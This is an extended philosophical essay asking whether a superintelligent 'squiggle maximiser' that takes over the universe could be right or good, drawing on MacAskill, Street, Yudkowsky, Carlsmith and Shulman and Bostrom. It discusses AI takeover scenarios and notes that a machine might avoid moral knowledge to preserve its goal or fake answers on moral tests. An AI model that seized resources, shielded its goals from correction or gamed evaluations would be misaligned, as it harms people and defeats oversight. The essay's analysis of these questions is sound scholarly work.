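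In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse similarly ask whether most people with power, if they had superintelligent advisers, would come to understand what makes a future good and be strongly motivated to bring it about. They report that a surprising number of people who read their drafts expected this even of a global dictator, if conditions were reasonably favourable.

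The motivation MacAskill and Moorhouse have in mind is the wish to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who wants to help the poor and believes that this is best doesn't have that wish if they would carry on in the same way after learning that something else would be better. MacAskill and Moorhouse think few people have it, since most pursue what they already like and show little interest in finding out whether it is worthwhile.

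One argument for convergence is that people already agree about a great deal. But much of what they agree on, such as health and wealth, is useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may disappear once everyone has enough of these things. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people have done very little moral reflection so far, so their views may be close only because they haven't had time to diverge, like two walkers who have just set off from the same place in different directions.

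Wealth might help, because people who can already buy everything they want for themselves may spend more on others. MacAskill and Moorhouse find little sign of this among billionaires, who own about $16 trillion between them. If that wealth earns 5 per cent a year, they make $800 billion, of which they give away about $50 billion, or roughly 6 per cent. But today's billionaires are a small and unusual group, and people millions of times richer might behave differently.

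In their main argument, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider morality both with and without objective truths. If there are no objective moral truths, they see little reason for different people to agree on exactly the same values. Even two people who want to maximise pleasure may disagree about which experiences are the most pleasant and which physical systems produce the most of them. If there are objective moral truths, they may well be strange and unwelcome. On an externalist view, people could learn these truths without being motivated to act on them. On an internalist view, learning them would change what people wanted, so some would prefer not to learn them.

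The point about internalism also applies to machines. A squiggle maximiser that expected moral knowledge to change its goal would have the same reason to avoid that knowledge as any other threat to its squiggles. The more reliably moral knowledge motivates, the stronger this reason becomes, so a good case for step 3 weakens the case for step 2. A machine might still learn moral truths by accident, or because it had to understand people's moral reasoning to predict their behaviour. But it could understand that reasoning without accepting it, just as one can understand why a religious community forbids pork without believing that eating pork is wrong.

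Motivated agents may also fail at step 4. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that even a society whose members all want the same future may not get it if competition between them shapes events more than anyone's decisions do. People might also make irreversible decisions before anyone has worked out which future is best. MacAskill now estimates that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is between 5 and 10 per cent of what it could be. He and Moorhouse are more hopeful about a compromise in which groups with different values divide up resources, so that even a small minority with the right values could get much of what it wants.

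Even if very different minds did converge, something other than goodness might explain their agreement, as with Eudoxus's animals. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest three other explanations for the spread of liberal values: historical accident, the needs of industrial economies and pressure to conform. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a divine revelation against it after years of pressure from the United States government. Similarly, if a thousand AI systems had all learned from the same data, their agreement would be little more evidence of what is right than the opinion of one.

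*Meta-ethics and AI* considers a superintelligence whose moral judgements are so far beyond human abilities that most people find them alien or incomprehensible. A child who trusts a mathematician can check some of the easier sums, but people would find it harder to check this machine's moral judgements. Testing it on moral questions they think they can already answer would be unreliable, because a machine trying to pass could give the expected answers without any moral insight, and a machine with real insight might fail by correcting a human mistake.

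### What an outcome says about its value

Bayes's rule, the rule for revising beliefs in light of new evidence, leads to a dilemma for the bridge premise. None of the authors discussed above presents the dilemma in this form, so its only support is the reasoning given here.

Suppose an observer gives a probability of 0.01 to the claim that X, a universe of squiggles, is the right outcome. The odds are then 1 to 99. If the machine produces X, the observer should multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio,

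P(the machine produces X, if X is right) / P(the machine produces X, if X is not right)

If the process is value-neutral, these two probabilities are equal by definition. Their ratio is 1, as it was for the agreement about energy, so the probability that X is right stays at 0.01 however likely the outcome was.

Now suppose that the machine is ten times as likely to produce X if X is right as if it is wrong. The odds become 10 to 99, a probability of about 0.09. The outcome is now evidence that X is right, but only because the process tracks value and so isn't value-neutral.

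| Likelihood ratio | Probability that X is right, starting from 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.09 |
| 99 | 0.50 |

The outcome is therefore evidence of what is right only if the process that produces it tracks value. Someone who argues from the outcome to its value has to show that the process does, which is the purpose of the four steps. A defender can consistently hold that the process tracks value, but can't also say, as people who predict squiggles usually do, that the machine acquired its goal more or less at random.

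The ratio also depends on how likely the four steps are. Suppose each has a probability of 0.8, given the steps before it, so that all four hold with probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. If they do, the machine produces X if X is right and doesn't produce it otherwise. If they don't, it produces X with probability 0.7 either way. Then

P(the machine produces X, if X is right) = 0.41 + 0.59 × 0.7 ≈ 0.82

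P(the machine produces X, if X is not right) = 0.59 × 0.7 ≈ 0.41

The ratio is about 2, so seeing squiggles would raise the probability that they are right only from 0.01 to about 0.02.

The same assumptions change the forecast much more. An observer who ignores the four steps gives squiggles a probability of 0.7, while one who accepts the figures above gives them 0.01 × 0.82 + 0.99 × 0.41, or about 0.42. Someone who trusts the machine's moral insight and thinks squiggles are almost certainly wrong should therefore become less confident that the machine will make them.

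Before the machine has acted, the observer has only a forecast, which is weaker evidence still. The observer might predict squiggles because most goals are pointless, which is no evidence that squiggles are right, or because the machine will do what is right, which requires already believing that squiggles are right. Similarly, nobody can reliably predict what a perfect calculator will show for a sum without some idea of the answer. A forecast would be some evidence in favour of squiggles if it were based on observation, for instance of several independently built machines with good moral judgement that all recommended squiggles, but the observer would need good reason to trust the machines' judgement.

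A moral realist might object that these probabilities make no sense. If squiggles are worthless, they are necessarily worthless, just as 91 is necessarily not prime, so nobody can meaningfully ask how the machine would behave if squiggles had value. But people who are unsure of a necessary truth can still assess evidence about it. A calculator that displays "prime" for every number gives no information about whether a particular large number is prime. Someone who doesn't know the answer can see this without imagining different arithmetic.

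### Street's Darwinian dilemma

The philosopher Sharon Street used similar reasoning against human values in her 2006 article "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value". She starts from the claim that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. For instance, parents who felt they ought to look after their children tended to leave more descendants. Darwin thought that if people were raised under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

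Street asks moral realists how this influence is related to the moral truths they believe in. If they are unrelated, it would be a remarkable coincidence for selection to have given people mostly true moral beliefs. If they are related, the natural explanation is that seeing moral truths helped people's ancestors to survive. Street thinks this is bad science, because there is a simpler explanation. Caring for children leads to more surviving descendants whether or not any moral truth requires it. She concludes that realism is false and that what is valuable depends on what creatures like us value. The dilemma about squiggles has a weaker conclusion, which is compatible with realism.

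If human distaste for squiggles is the product of a value-neutral process, as Street's argument implies, people may well have a reason to be less sure that squiggles are worthless. But this doesn't make squiggles any more likely to be right than any other outcome, because the process that would produce them is value-neutral too.

David Enoch defended realism against this kind of challenge in 2010. He assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Natural selection favours creatures whose attitudes help them survive, so it tends to produce creatures that value survival and things connected with it. Human moral beliefs therefore match the truth reasonably often, even though moral truths played no part in selection. On this account, the match isn't a coincidence, because the survival that selection promotes happens to be good.

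Critics object that Enoch defends moral beliefs by relying on one of them, that survival is good. Realists can answer that every defence of a basic way of knowing relies on what it defends. Nobody can show that eyesight is generally reliable without relying on the senses at some point. This is a fair answer, and it shows that realists have a consistent view of their own reliability. But a squiggle maximiser could give a parallel defence by assuming that squiggles are good and pointing out that its training led it to value them. So an undecided onlooker can't use Enoch's argument to choose between the people and the machine.

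Other realists emphasise reasoning. Natural selection presumably favoured people who could count predators, not prove theorems about infinite sets, yet people learned to do both. Similarly, they may have started by caring for relatives and then reasoned their way to concern for strangers and animals, which does little for their genes. MacAskill and Moorhouse caution that people judge moral progress by values that the same history gave them, so it's unsurprising that this history seems to lead in the right direction.

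If reasoning extended people's moral knowledge, a more intelligent mind might extend it further, which would support step 2. But the people in this story already cared about somebody, and they became convinced through reasoning that others were similar in the ways that mattered. A squiggle maximiser has no such concern to extend, so even noticing every similarity between people would give it no reason to spare them.

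## If no values are objectively correct

Someone who accepts Street's argument and gives up moral realism may also conclude that if no outcome is objectively better than another, nobody is entitled to prefer a different future to the one that is coming. This fourth bridge premise only denies that people who object to squiggles have grounds for their objection, so it doesn't require any trust in evolution or in the machine's wisdom.

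The premise combines the claim that there are no facts about which outcome is objectively better with the claim that people are not permitted to take sides. A person can accept the first claim and reject the second. Whether the second follows from the first depends on which theory of moral language replaces moral realism.

### If every moral claim is false

Error theory, which the philosopher J. L. Mackie defended in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), implies that all claims about what ought or ought not to happen are false. These include both "squiggles ought not to fill the universe" and "squiggles ought to fill the universe". Anyone who uses error theory to reject the first claim must therefore give up the second as well.

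The weaker claim that nobody is entitled to stop the squiggles also relies on a moral word, "entitled". In a country with no traffic law, drivers have neither a legal right to use the left side of the road nor a legal duty to keep off it. Someone who shouted "You have no legal right to drive there, so get out of my way!" would be appealing to a law that doesn't exist. Likewise, if there are no moral facts, people who resist the machine have no moral right to do so, but they also break no moral rule.

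People can have preferences without having a moral right to them. An error theorist can want her children to live, realise that a squiggle maximiser would kill them, and vote to close the laboratory. More radical error theorists deny that there are reasons of any kind. If they are right, she has no reason to save her children or to stand aside, but she still wants to save them.

The likely future is not justified by default when nobody has a case against it. Leaving a machine switched on is something people do, just like switching it off, so if engineers need a justification for switching it off, they also need one for leaving it on.

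### Right for us and right for the machine

Relativists think some moral claims can be true, but only relative to a standard. Suppose standard H ranks futures by how well lives go, and standard S ranks them by the number of squiggles. It can be true both that flourishing is right by H and that squiggles are right by S, just as a tomato can be a fruit to a botanist and a vegetable to a cook. Neither ranking depends on how likely each future is.

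Popper's moral futurist proposes a third standard, by which whatever wins is right. But relativists think there is no neutral standpoint from which this standard outranks H, so they can't use it to correct people who judge by H. H also still applies after the last person dies. A historian can say that a tackle was legal under the football rules of 1890, although nobody plays by them any more. Likewise, a universe of squiggles would still be wrong by the standards of the people it had replaced.

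Relativists cannot consistently hold that no group should impose its values on another, as Bernard Williams explained in *Morality* (1972). That would be a rule for every group, whatever its own standards, and relativists deny that any such rule exists. If a society's standards require it to defend itself, relativism gives it no reason to stop.

It is also doubtful that a squiggle maximiser has a moral standard. Relativists usually take a moral standard to be a culture's code, which its members teach to children and use to criticise one another. The maximiser's rule for scoring outcomes need not be taught to anyone or used to criticise anyone.

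### Judging by the values one has

On the simplest form of subjectivism, "squiggles are bad" means roughly "I disapprove of squiggles", so most people who say it are telling the truth. The speaker in the original case called human distaste irrelevant, but on this view that distaste is what makes these people's judgement true. If the speaker approves of squiggles, "squiggles should happen" is true when the speaker says it. The speaker's approval makes it true, and the forecast matters only if the speaker approves of whatever is likely.

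Expressivists think that moral sentences express attitudes rather than report them, much as a groan expresses pain. A. J. Ayer defended an early version in 1936, and Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard later developed more careful ones. Expressivism makes better sense of moral disagreement than simple subjectivism does. If one person says squiggles are good and another says they are bad, subjectivism implies that both may be reporting their feelings correctly. On an expressivist account, they disagree the way a couple does when one wants to move abroad and the other wants to stay.

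An expressivist can interpret "no outcome is really better" in two ways. It may mean that the world contains no facts about what is better, in which case nothing follows about what to want. Or it may express indifference between the outcomes, which people who aren't indifferent needn't share.

Simple subjectivism is awkward for opponents of squiggles, because if people's approval makes things good, a machine could make squiggles good by altering people until they approved of them.

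### A fixed question

Yudkowsky discussed a problem like this after the philosopher Toby Ord offered a summary of his view. Ord asked whether "I should do X" meant that I would try to do X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky replied in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), where he imagines a machine built to do whatever its programmer wants. It scores outcomes like this:

| The programmer's desire | What exists | Score |
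|---|---|---|
| Weak, for X | 20 of X | 20 |
| Weak, for X | 30 of Y | 0 |
| Strong, for Y | 20 of X | 0 |
| Strong, for Y | 30 of Y | 60 |

At first, the programmer weakly wants X, which is hard to obtain. The machine gets a higher score by making the programmer strongly want Y, which is easy to make, and then making a great deal of it. This satisfies the programmer but ruins the world. Yudkowsky suggests iron atoms for Y, because they are very stable.

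If people judged futures as this machine does, they would be glad to let someone alter them to want something easy to get. A reader objected that people who take up ascetic philosophies seem to change themselves in this way. Another replied that ascetics usually change what they want as a means to an end, and keep the deeper values that made a simple life attractive.

Yudkowsky then compares two calculators. When someone presses 2, + and 3, the first is built to calculate 2 + 3, while the second is built to calculate what it will itself display. Whatever the second displays is the correct answer to its question, even if it displays 7.

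He thinks people are like the first calculator. In his view, "right" refers to a fixed question, roughly what will keep my people from harm, how we can all have more fun and more control over our lives, and a thousand other things. The question is in people's brains, but it is too complicated for them to write down. Moral arguments can change their answers, and even what they count as a moral argument, but all these changes develop from the same starting point.

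A person who infers that an outcome ought to happen because it is probable treats the universe like the second calculator. Whatever the universe produces is then right because the universe produced it, so no outcome could be a mistake.

One reader thought the designers of Yudkowsky's machine could easily repair it by defining the programmer's wishes as whatever the programmer wanted before the machine started running. Whether or not this would work as engineering, it supports Yudkowsky's philosophical point, because it specifies which wishes count before anyone can tamper with them.

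### The pebble-sorters

About two days later, Yudkowsky illustrated the view with the story *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps*, about the pebble-sorters he would soon mention in his reply to Roko. They make correct heaps and scatter incorrect ones, but can't explain what makes a heap correct. A great leader once built a heap of 91, which later generations scattered with regret. Two countries fought a war over heaps of 1,957 until a philosopher placed a heap of 19 beside a heap of 103, two numbers whose product is 1,957.

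The pebble-sorters are looking for heaps with a prime number of pebbles, though they don't realise it. This rules out heaps of 91 (7 × 13) and 1,957 (19 × 103). So they make real discoveries and mistakes about heaps. Some of them also expect any sufficiently intelligent machine to build only correct heaps.

A reader discussing *Sorting pebbles into correct heaps* pointed out that such a machine would easily see that the creatures meant prime numbers, so it wouldn't make a heap of 8 if they programmed it to make "correct" heaps. The reader concluded that anyone who builds a machine able to communicate with people will naturally give it a similar morality. Another reader answered that people also know that 8 is an incorrect number of pebbles, and asked whether anybody planned to spend their life sorting pebbles as a result.

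The second reader has the better argument. Understanding a word doesn't commit anyone to pursuing what it names, so the first reader's conclusion depends on whether the programmers made the machine care about correct heaps. On Yudkowsky's view, a squiggle maximiser can understand "right" without caring about it, just as people can understand "correct heap" without caring about correct heaps. It may know better than any human which acts would protect people and let them have fun. When it dismantles the Earth, it is indifferent to what is right rather than mistaken about it, because it is looking for the acts that produce the most squiggles.

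### Whether this is relativism under another name

Several readers thought Yudkowsky had described relativism without admitting it. One agreed that an act can be objectively good or bad by a particular person's concerns, but saw no objective way to call one set of concerns more correct than another. A defender replied that Yudkowsky was willing to call a paperclip maximiser an abomination, which a relativist surely wouldn't do. That reply is weak, because relativists can condemn whatever violates their own standards.

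A better reply concerns what "right" means. A relativist treats it like "here", which refers to a different place depending on who says it, so squiggles can be right for the maximiser. Yudkowsky treats it like "Paris", which refers to the same place whoever says it. On his view, making squiggles isn't right even for the maximiser, just as 8 isn't prime even for people who like heaps of 8.

But the machine could make a parallel claim. If it used the word "squight" for whatever leads to the most squiggles, it could correctly say that people who plant gardens aren't mistaken about what is squight, only indifferent to it. Yudkowsky can agree with all of this. The critics seem to be correct that no neutral standard settles whether to live by what is right or by what is squight, and whether to call that relativism is mostly a question of wording. But this doesn't support arguing from what is likely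 to what ought to happen, because neither "right" nor "squight" means "likely".

The comparison with Paris has an implausible implication when the other speakers are more like us. In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons imagined a twin Earth whose inhabitants also use a word "right" to praise, blame and decide what to do, but their use of it tracks different features of actions than ours does. A visitor from Earth would naturally say that the two peoples disagree about what is right, but if the word names a different standard on each planet, they are merely talking about different things.

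Ord raised a related difficulty about individuals. Suppose Mary values only her own pleasure, but certain arguments would persuade her to value everyone's, and no further argument would change her mind. Ord asked whether her fixed question is about her own pleasure or everyone's. Yudkowsky answered that it includes both her present aim and the way she responds to arguments. On his view, "should" refers to where these would lead her, which in this case is probably everyone's pleasure.

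Ord then imagined that Mary would approve today of the values she will have tomorrow, and tomorrow of the values she will have the day after, but that today she would reject those later values. Did two good changes add up to a bad one? Yudkowsky was willing to call such a sequence progress, since the ancient Greeks might well be horrified by parts of modern life. He conceded that people who heard the same arguments in different orders might end up with quite different values, but still thought that modern people and the Greeks shared a "frame of moral reference" which a paperclip maximiser lacks. However, if two people's values could diverge in this way, even humans might not all be asking the same question.

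### Why human values should prevail

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), takes this possibility much further. Together with the other essays in his series on AI and control, it suggests a powerful argument against favouring human values:

1. Human values come from a contingent history, and no moral truth confirms them.
2. People's values differ, and agree mainly about familiar cases.
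3. When someone optimises very hard for one set of values, small differences between sets become enormous.
4. So a universe optimised for another person's values might be nearly as worthless, by one's own, as a universe of squiggles.
5. So people who favour human values over an AI's are only being partial to their own group.

Step 3 generalises a claim Yudkowsky has long made about machines. Two measures can agree about ordinary options and diverge completely at the extremes. Carlsmith quotes Alexander's comparison with trains around San Francisco, where several lines share track for a while and then end in distant towns. For example, almost every moral view recommends giving to charity, but a utilitarian who took the theory to its extreme might eventually fill the universe with rats on heroin.

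Carlsmith gives the example of two utilitarians who have nearly everything in common, except that one wants as much pleasure as possible and the other only wants to prevent suffering. Given unlimited power, the first would fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. Carlsmith also has friends who would accept endless repetition of a single perfect experience. Yudkowsky thinks such a future would lose almost all its value, so by his values these friends are something like paperclip maximisers.

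By step 3, people shouldn't trust even their own future selves with the universe, because a book, a love affair or a bout of indigestion may change their values slightly. Carlsmith doesn't attribute this conclusion to Yudkowsky or accept it himself, but he thinks Yudkowsky's assumptions tend to lead to it.

In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, Carlsmith reconstructs a similar charge by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expects human values to keep changing even without AI, more through competition and accident than through reasoning, until our descendants' values are very different from ours. He thinks people who fear AI but not their own descendants are just hostile to outsiders. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett likewise calls the preference for human over AI values "largely arbitrary and baseless" from an impartial point of view. He expects AI systems to learn social and moral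 concepts from human data, and thinks they will probably be conscious.

Barnett's case is strongest for machines that resemble people in these ways, but a squiggle maximiser need not resemble people in any way that matters to his argument. Carlsmith also thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs will have roughly human values from the claim that they will fit into a human economy.

Step 3 is open to doubt too. Carlsmith cites the researcher Katja Grace, who observes that a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet programs that learn to draw faces hardly ever leave out the nose. Similarly, the differences between real people may not be the kind that ruins everything. Carlsmith thinks that a great many humans, given control of the future, would produce something far better than paperclips.

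But if step 3 is true, it counts against giving anyone unlimited power, including the machine that is likely to get it. Carlsmith points out that people have never had identical values, and have lived together partly by preventing anyone from imposing their own on everyone else. Dividing power isn't enough by itself, since a universe of competing staple and drawing-pin maximisers might not be much better than one run by a paperclip maximiser.

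### Doubting one's values and siding with the winner

Steps 1 and 2 may well make people less sure of their values. A juror who is unsure whether the defendant is guilty has reason to ask for more evidence and listen to the other jurors, but not to vote with whichever juror is strongest. Similarly, people who doubt their values have reason to reflect, consult those who disagree, and avoid decisions they can't reverse. Their doubt therefore counts against turning every star into squiggles, which is about as irreversible as a decision can be.

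The fact that someone could have had different values doesn't by itself give them a reason to abandon the ones they have. If a man had married someone else, he would have had different children and loved them instead, but realising this doesn't make him love his actual children any less.

Hanson suggests that we are glad the ancient Greeks failed to make us more like them. Carlsmith replies that nearly everyone is glad to have the values they have. If people accidentally created a civilisation devoted to maximising suffering, its members would be glad that nobody had prevented it. He thinks a better question is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, after reflection, that they had failed. Perhaps Aristotle could have come to see that slavery was wrong, and been glad that later people abolished it. But the more firmly Hanson insists that values change through causes other than reasoning,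 the less he can assume that the Greeks would approve.

In a talk, Carlsmith shares Alexander's fear that good values may lose out in competition to "locust-like" agents that seek only growth and power. The locusts would win because they devoted everything to winning, which is no reason to think their values are better.

### Whether shaping the future is tyranny

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis treats the claim that people aren't entitled to choose the future as a moral objection, which error theory can't do. He imagines a generation that can decide the values of all later generations. If these "conditioners" believed in an objective moral law, they could pass it on as old birds teach young ones to fly. Without that belief, Lewis thinks, they are more like poultry-keepers, who shape their birds for their own purposes, and he concludes that power without objective values is tyranny.

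In his essay on the book, Carlsmith objects that Lewis mainly shows how frightening it would be if there were no objective values, which is no evidence that there are any. He also thinks Lewis uses "tyranny" too broadly. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who wants only paperclips, and someone diverts it so that it creates Bob instead, who loves joy and is pleased to exist. That person has not rewired the brain of an existing Alice, and Bob is as free as anyone else to act on what he loves.

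Carlsmith admits that the distinction is hardest to apply to creatures whose values are still forming. When a parent teaches a small child to share, there may be no definite answer to what the child would want on reflection. Training an AI system raises a similar worry, since engineers repeatedly alter a mind that already exists. He thinks that consent matters here and that presenting someone with an argument is very different from adjusting their neurons.

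Carlsmith sees no reason to privilege leaving the future's values to nature, even as a way to avoid tyranny altogether. Nature has produced parasitic wasps and smallpox, and any other agents who took control would have no more of a mandate than the people who gave it up. Lewis asked how people could use their sense of duty to decide whether to keep it, when that sense was itself in question. Carlsmith answers that people can refuse to give up their love of joy because they love joy and can see what they would lose. This is an intelligible reason for refusing, though it doesn't prove that joy is objectively good.

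### Tolerance and fairness as values

People who say that nobody is entitled to impose their values often seem to be appealing to tolerance. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith imagines a sect of honest, law-abiding people who spend their money on paperclips and stack boxes of them in their gardens. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors. If the sect grew rich by fair means and eventually turned most of the galaxies into paperclips, while leaving everybody else safe and comfortable, Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste but a very different wrong from killing people and taking what they have.

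Carlsmith doesn't claim that tolerance is neutral. A tolerant person gives some weight to what others want just because they want it, but still has to decide which wishes to honour. For example, he would let the sect fill its gardens with paperclips but wouldn't let a sadist use his garden as a torture chamber. *Niceness is unnatural* argues that human kindness depends on the details of our ancestors' lives and of our brains, and that evolution could have found other ways to serve the same purpose. If so, we have no reason to expect every intelligent mind to be tolerant.

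Fairness is a substantive value as well. Yudkowsky once proposed that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer, to the extent that their wishes would agree. He wanted the programmers to include everyone's wishes and not only their own, partly out of fairness and partly because people should act as they would want others to act in their place. Carlsmith thinks the same considerations may require including AI systems, if some that matter morally exist by then. If having different values were enough to exclude them, it would exclude many humans too.

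The impartial worry is strongest if no values are objectively correct. Someone who accepts it may have to give an AI with strange goals a share of the future, even if the AI's satisfaction turns out not to count as a benefit in itself. But in the squiggle case the machine takes everything, not just a share. The complaint against human partiality depends on fairness, and it is more clearly unfair for the machine to take everything than for people to try to prevent that.

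The machine would not make that complaint. Suppose it could turn someone's garden into 3 million squiggles but would lose 5 million in the struggle to take it. It leaves the garden alone, and a neighbour might think it tolerant. When better weapons reduce the loss to 1 million, it takes the garden, because it never gave any weight to the owner's wish to keep it.

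## Whether a universe of squiggles could be good

The neighbour who loses a garden to the machine has a grievance, but the squiggles might still be worth more than the flowers they replace. Someone could defend a universe of squiggles on its merits, without appealing to its probability. Whether this defence works depends on what makes an outcome good. Hedonists think that only pleasant experiences are good in themselves, and desire theorists think that what matters is whether creatures get what they want. Other philosophers list several goods, such as knowledge and friendship, that they think are worth having whether or not anyone wants them.

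The same case can test each view. A single squiggle maximiser takes every star it can reach and gets everything it wants. In one version it has no experiences, and in the other it does.

### Pleasure and pain

If the maximiser feels nothing, a hedonist gives its universe a score of zero, the same as an empty one. The hedonist therefore ranks it below a universe of happy people and above a universe of miserable ones.

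The machine's power doesn't show that it feels anything. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates this with an imaginary time machine that performs a random series of actions. If the universe doesn't end up full of paperclips, it goes back and tries a different series. The final history would contain factories, probes and good defences, and an observer would think a brilliant planner was responsible, although the device never plans. Nobody can build one, but the example makes it plausible that a process can steer the world very effectively without experience.

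Soares goes further and is about 90 per cent confident that if people produced hundreds of unrelated superintelligent systems at random, fewer than one in a hundred would be conscious. He thinks consciousness arose in humans through accidents of their evolutionary history. But he doesn't set out most of the theory behind his estimate, so it is hard to check.

If the maximiser does have experiences, the hedonist needs to know what they are like, because getting what one wants isn't the same as enjoying it. The machine might feel pleasure at each new squiggle, or constant dread of losing one. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suggest that evolution may have made animals' pains stronger than their pleasures, because an animal can lose all its future offspring by staying in a fire for a few moments, whereas no single meal brings a comparable gain. Engineers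 could avoid this imbalance and build minds whose pleasures were as intense as the pain of the worst torture. But nobody designed the squiggle maximiser to be happy, so there is no particular reason to expect it to be.

The maximiser may also build other minds to work for it. Pain seems to be an efficient way to get an animal to protect its body, and a machine that didn't care about suffering might use it in its workers. If, to use invented figures, the maximiser enjoyed a million units of pleasure a year while ten billion workers each suffered a thousandth of a unit, the suffering would total ten million units. The universe would then be worse than an empty one by nine million units a year.

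If the squiggles themselves could feel pleasure, a hedonist might welcome them, as in the pleasure-maximising future that Bostrom considered. The AI researcher Paul Christiano is more doubtful. Even if a machine's goal is to make some kind of object, and those objects happen to have worthwhile experiences, he expects little value because nobody is trying to make the experiences good.

### Desires that nobody feels

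The maximiser seems to fare better under desire theories, because it wanted one thing and got as much of it as the universe allowed. These theories also make it easier for a machine to count morally. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if a preference is just whatever best explains the behaviour of an intelligent, goal-directed system, then a machine can clearly have preferences, and we don't have to settle whether it is conscious. According to *Carl Shulman on the moral status of current and future AI systems*, Shulman focuses more on whether AI systems have desires and interests than on whether they are conscious.

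The trouble is that such desires are very cheap to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a mind whose only wish is that there be at least fourteen stars. An engineer could make a billion of these minds, and all of them would have everything they wanted from the start. Someone who doubts that this would be a great benefit can add a condition to the theory, but it is not obvious which condition would exclude squiggles:

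- Some philosophers ignore unreasonable desires, such as a wish to count all the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. A wish for squiggles looks much the same. But whoever applies this condition is judging what is worth wanting, so desire alone no longer determines what is good.
- Others count a desire only if the agent wants to have it. The maximiser probably passes this test, since it has reason to go on wanting squiggles.
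- A desire might count only if somebody feels it, which excludes the maximiser without experiences and admits the other one.

Parfit discussed a further restriction, the Success Theory, on which a person's life goes better only when they fulfil desires about their own life. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, he imagines being an exile who can't communicate with his children. If an avalanche kills one of them without his knowledge, the Success Theory implies that his life goes no worse, although he badly wanted the child to live. The theory does count some of his wishes about his children, such as the wish to give them a good start in life, because his success as a parent is part of his life. By this standard, squiggles that appear by chance in a distant galaxy don't make the maximiser's life go better, but squiggles it has worked to produce may well do so.

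Even if an unconscious machine can't benefit from anything, that doesn't settle how people should treat it. In *Once More Without Feeling*, Mogensen asks whether only welfare subjects, beings whose lives can go better or worse for them, have moral standing. He draws on Warren Quinn's distinction between the morality of humanity, which is concerned with promoting welfare, and the morality of respect, which isn't. If people can owe respect to a being without welfare, they might wrong the maximiser by breaking a promise to it. But that wouldn't mean the world gets better each time the maximiser gets another squiggle.

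### One vast desire against many small ones

Suppose the maximiser's desire does count. We then need a common scale to compare its satisfaction with everyone else's. The example below uses invented numbers. The squiggle universe contains one maximiser and 10⁴⁰ squiggles. The alternative contains ten billion people who each have 1,000 wishes, of which 800 come true. Nobody there builds a maximiser, so there is no maximiser with an unsatisfied desire.

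| How desires are compared | Squiggle universe | Universe of people |
|---|---|---|
| Each mind counts equally, from 0 (no wishes fulfilled) to 1 (all fulfilled) | 1 | 8 billion |
| One point for each squiggle or fulfilled wish | 10⁴⁰ | 8 trillion |
| Each mind counts in proportion to its size, and the maximiser is a trillion times larger than a human mind | 1 trillion | 8 billion |
| Each mind counts equally, but only if it is conscious, and the maximiser isn't | 0 | 8 billion |

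The second method gives squiggles an enormous lead, but the lead depends on an arbitrary choice of units. If Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser timed its paperclips in milliseconds instead of seconds, every score would be a thousand times higher, but the machine would make the same choices. Shulman and Bostrom explain that this holds for any agent in standard utility theory. Its choices show how strongly it prefers one thing to another, but not how strong its preferences are compared with another agent's.

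The first row of the table avoids this problem by giving every mind an equal say. But then a digital thermostat could count for as much as a person, and it makes no difference how deeply anyone feels about what they want. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* accepts that comparing desires across minds requires value judgements, and argues that the method's greater moral soundness makes up for its lost objectivity. That seems right, since each row reflects a different judgement about what makes a desire matter.

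Another method weights desires by the bargaining power of those who have them. This comes closest to favouring the likely winner, because the power that strengthens the maximiser's bargaining position also makes it likely to win. Shulman and Bostrom think the method comes perilously close to "might makes right". It also offers no guidance to a powerful person who wants to help the weak regardless of what they can offer in return.

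The number of minds matters too. In the first row, the maximiser could raise its score from 1 to a trillion by running a trillion copies of itself. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two claims, that one digital mind might outweigh a human and that a huge crowd of them might. The difference matters here because many people would let a crowd outweigh an individual but would not let one very greedy individual outweigh a crowd. It is also unclear whether exact copies are separate individuals, and if they aren't, copying would not raise the maximiser's score.

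### Knowledge and achievement without company

Philosophers who list goods disagree about what to include, but Shulman and Bostrom mention knowledge, achievement, friendship, moral virtue and the appreciation of beauty. A machine that takes over galaxies would understand physics far better than any human does. It might also do well on achievement. The philosophers Thomas Hurka and John Tasioulas think the best achievements meet challenging goals through plans with many layers of smaller plans, and converting a galaxy would presumably need many such layers.

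The other three goods would be missing. The maximiser has no friends, never does anything because it is right, and sees no beauty in squiggles, which it would make just as readily if they were ugly. Whether this future is good therefore depends on how many kinds of good a future needs. Someone who adds up the goods may be impressed by the amount of knowledge, but someone who thinks a good life needs some of each will not be.

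Even the knowledge may be temporary. Once the maximiser has used up everything else, it can make a few more squiggles out of its own memory and factories, if this doesn't endanger the ones it already has. The final state would then contain only copies of the same small shape, with no knowledge or complicated machinery.

Perfectionists think that a good life consists in developing and exercising a creature's characteristic capacities. For Aristotle, a being flourishes by fulfilling its *telos*, or natural purpose. Shulman and Bostrom note that a digital mind might get its telos from its creator's intentions or from the process that shaped it. These give opposite results in Yudkowsky's version of the story, where the developers never intended the machine to want squiggles. The machine is a failure by its developers' intentions, but it may be flourishing by the standard of the process that shaped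 it. A successful parasite also flourishes in this sense, however, and that hardly shows that there ought to be more parasites.

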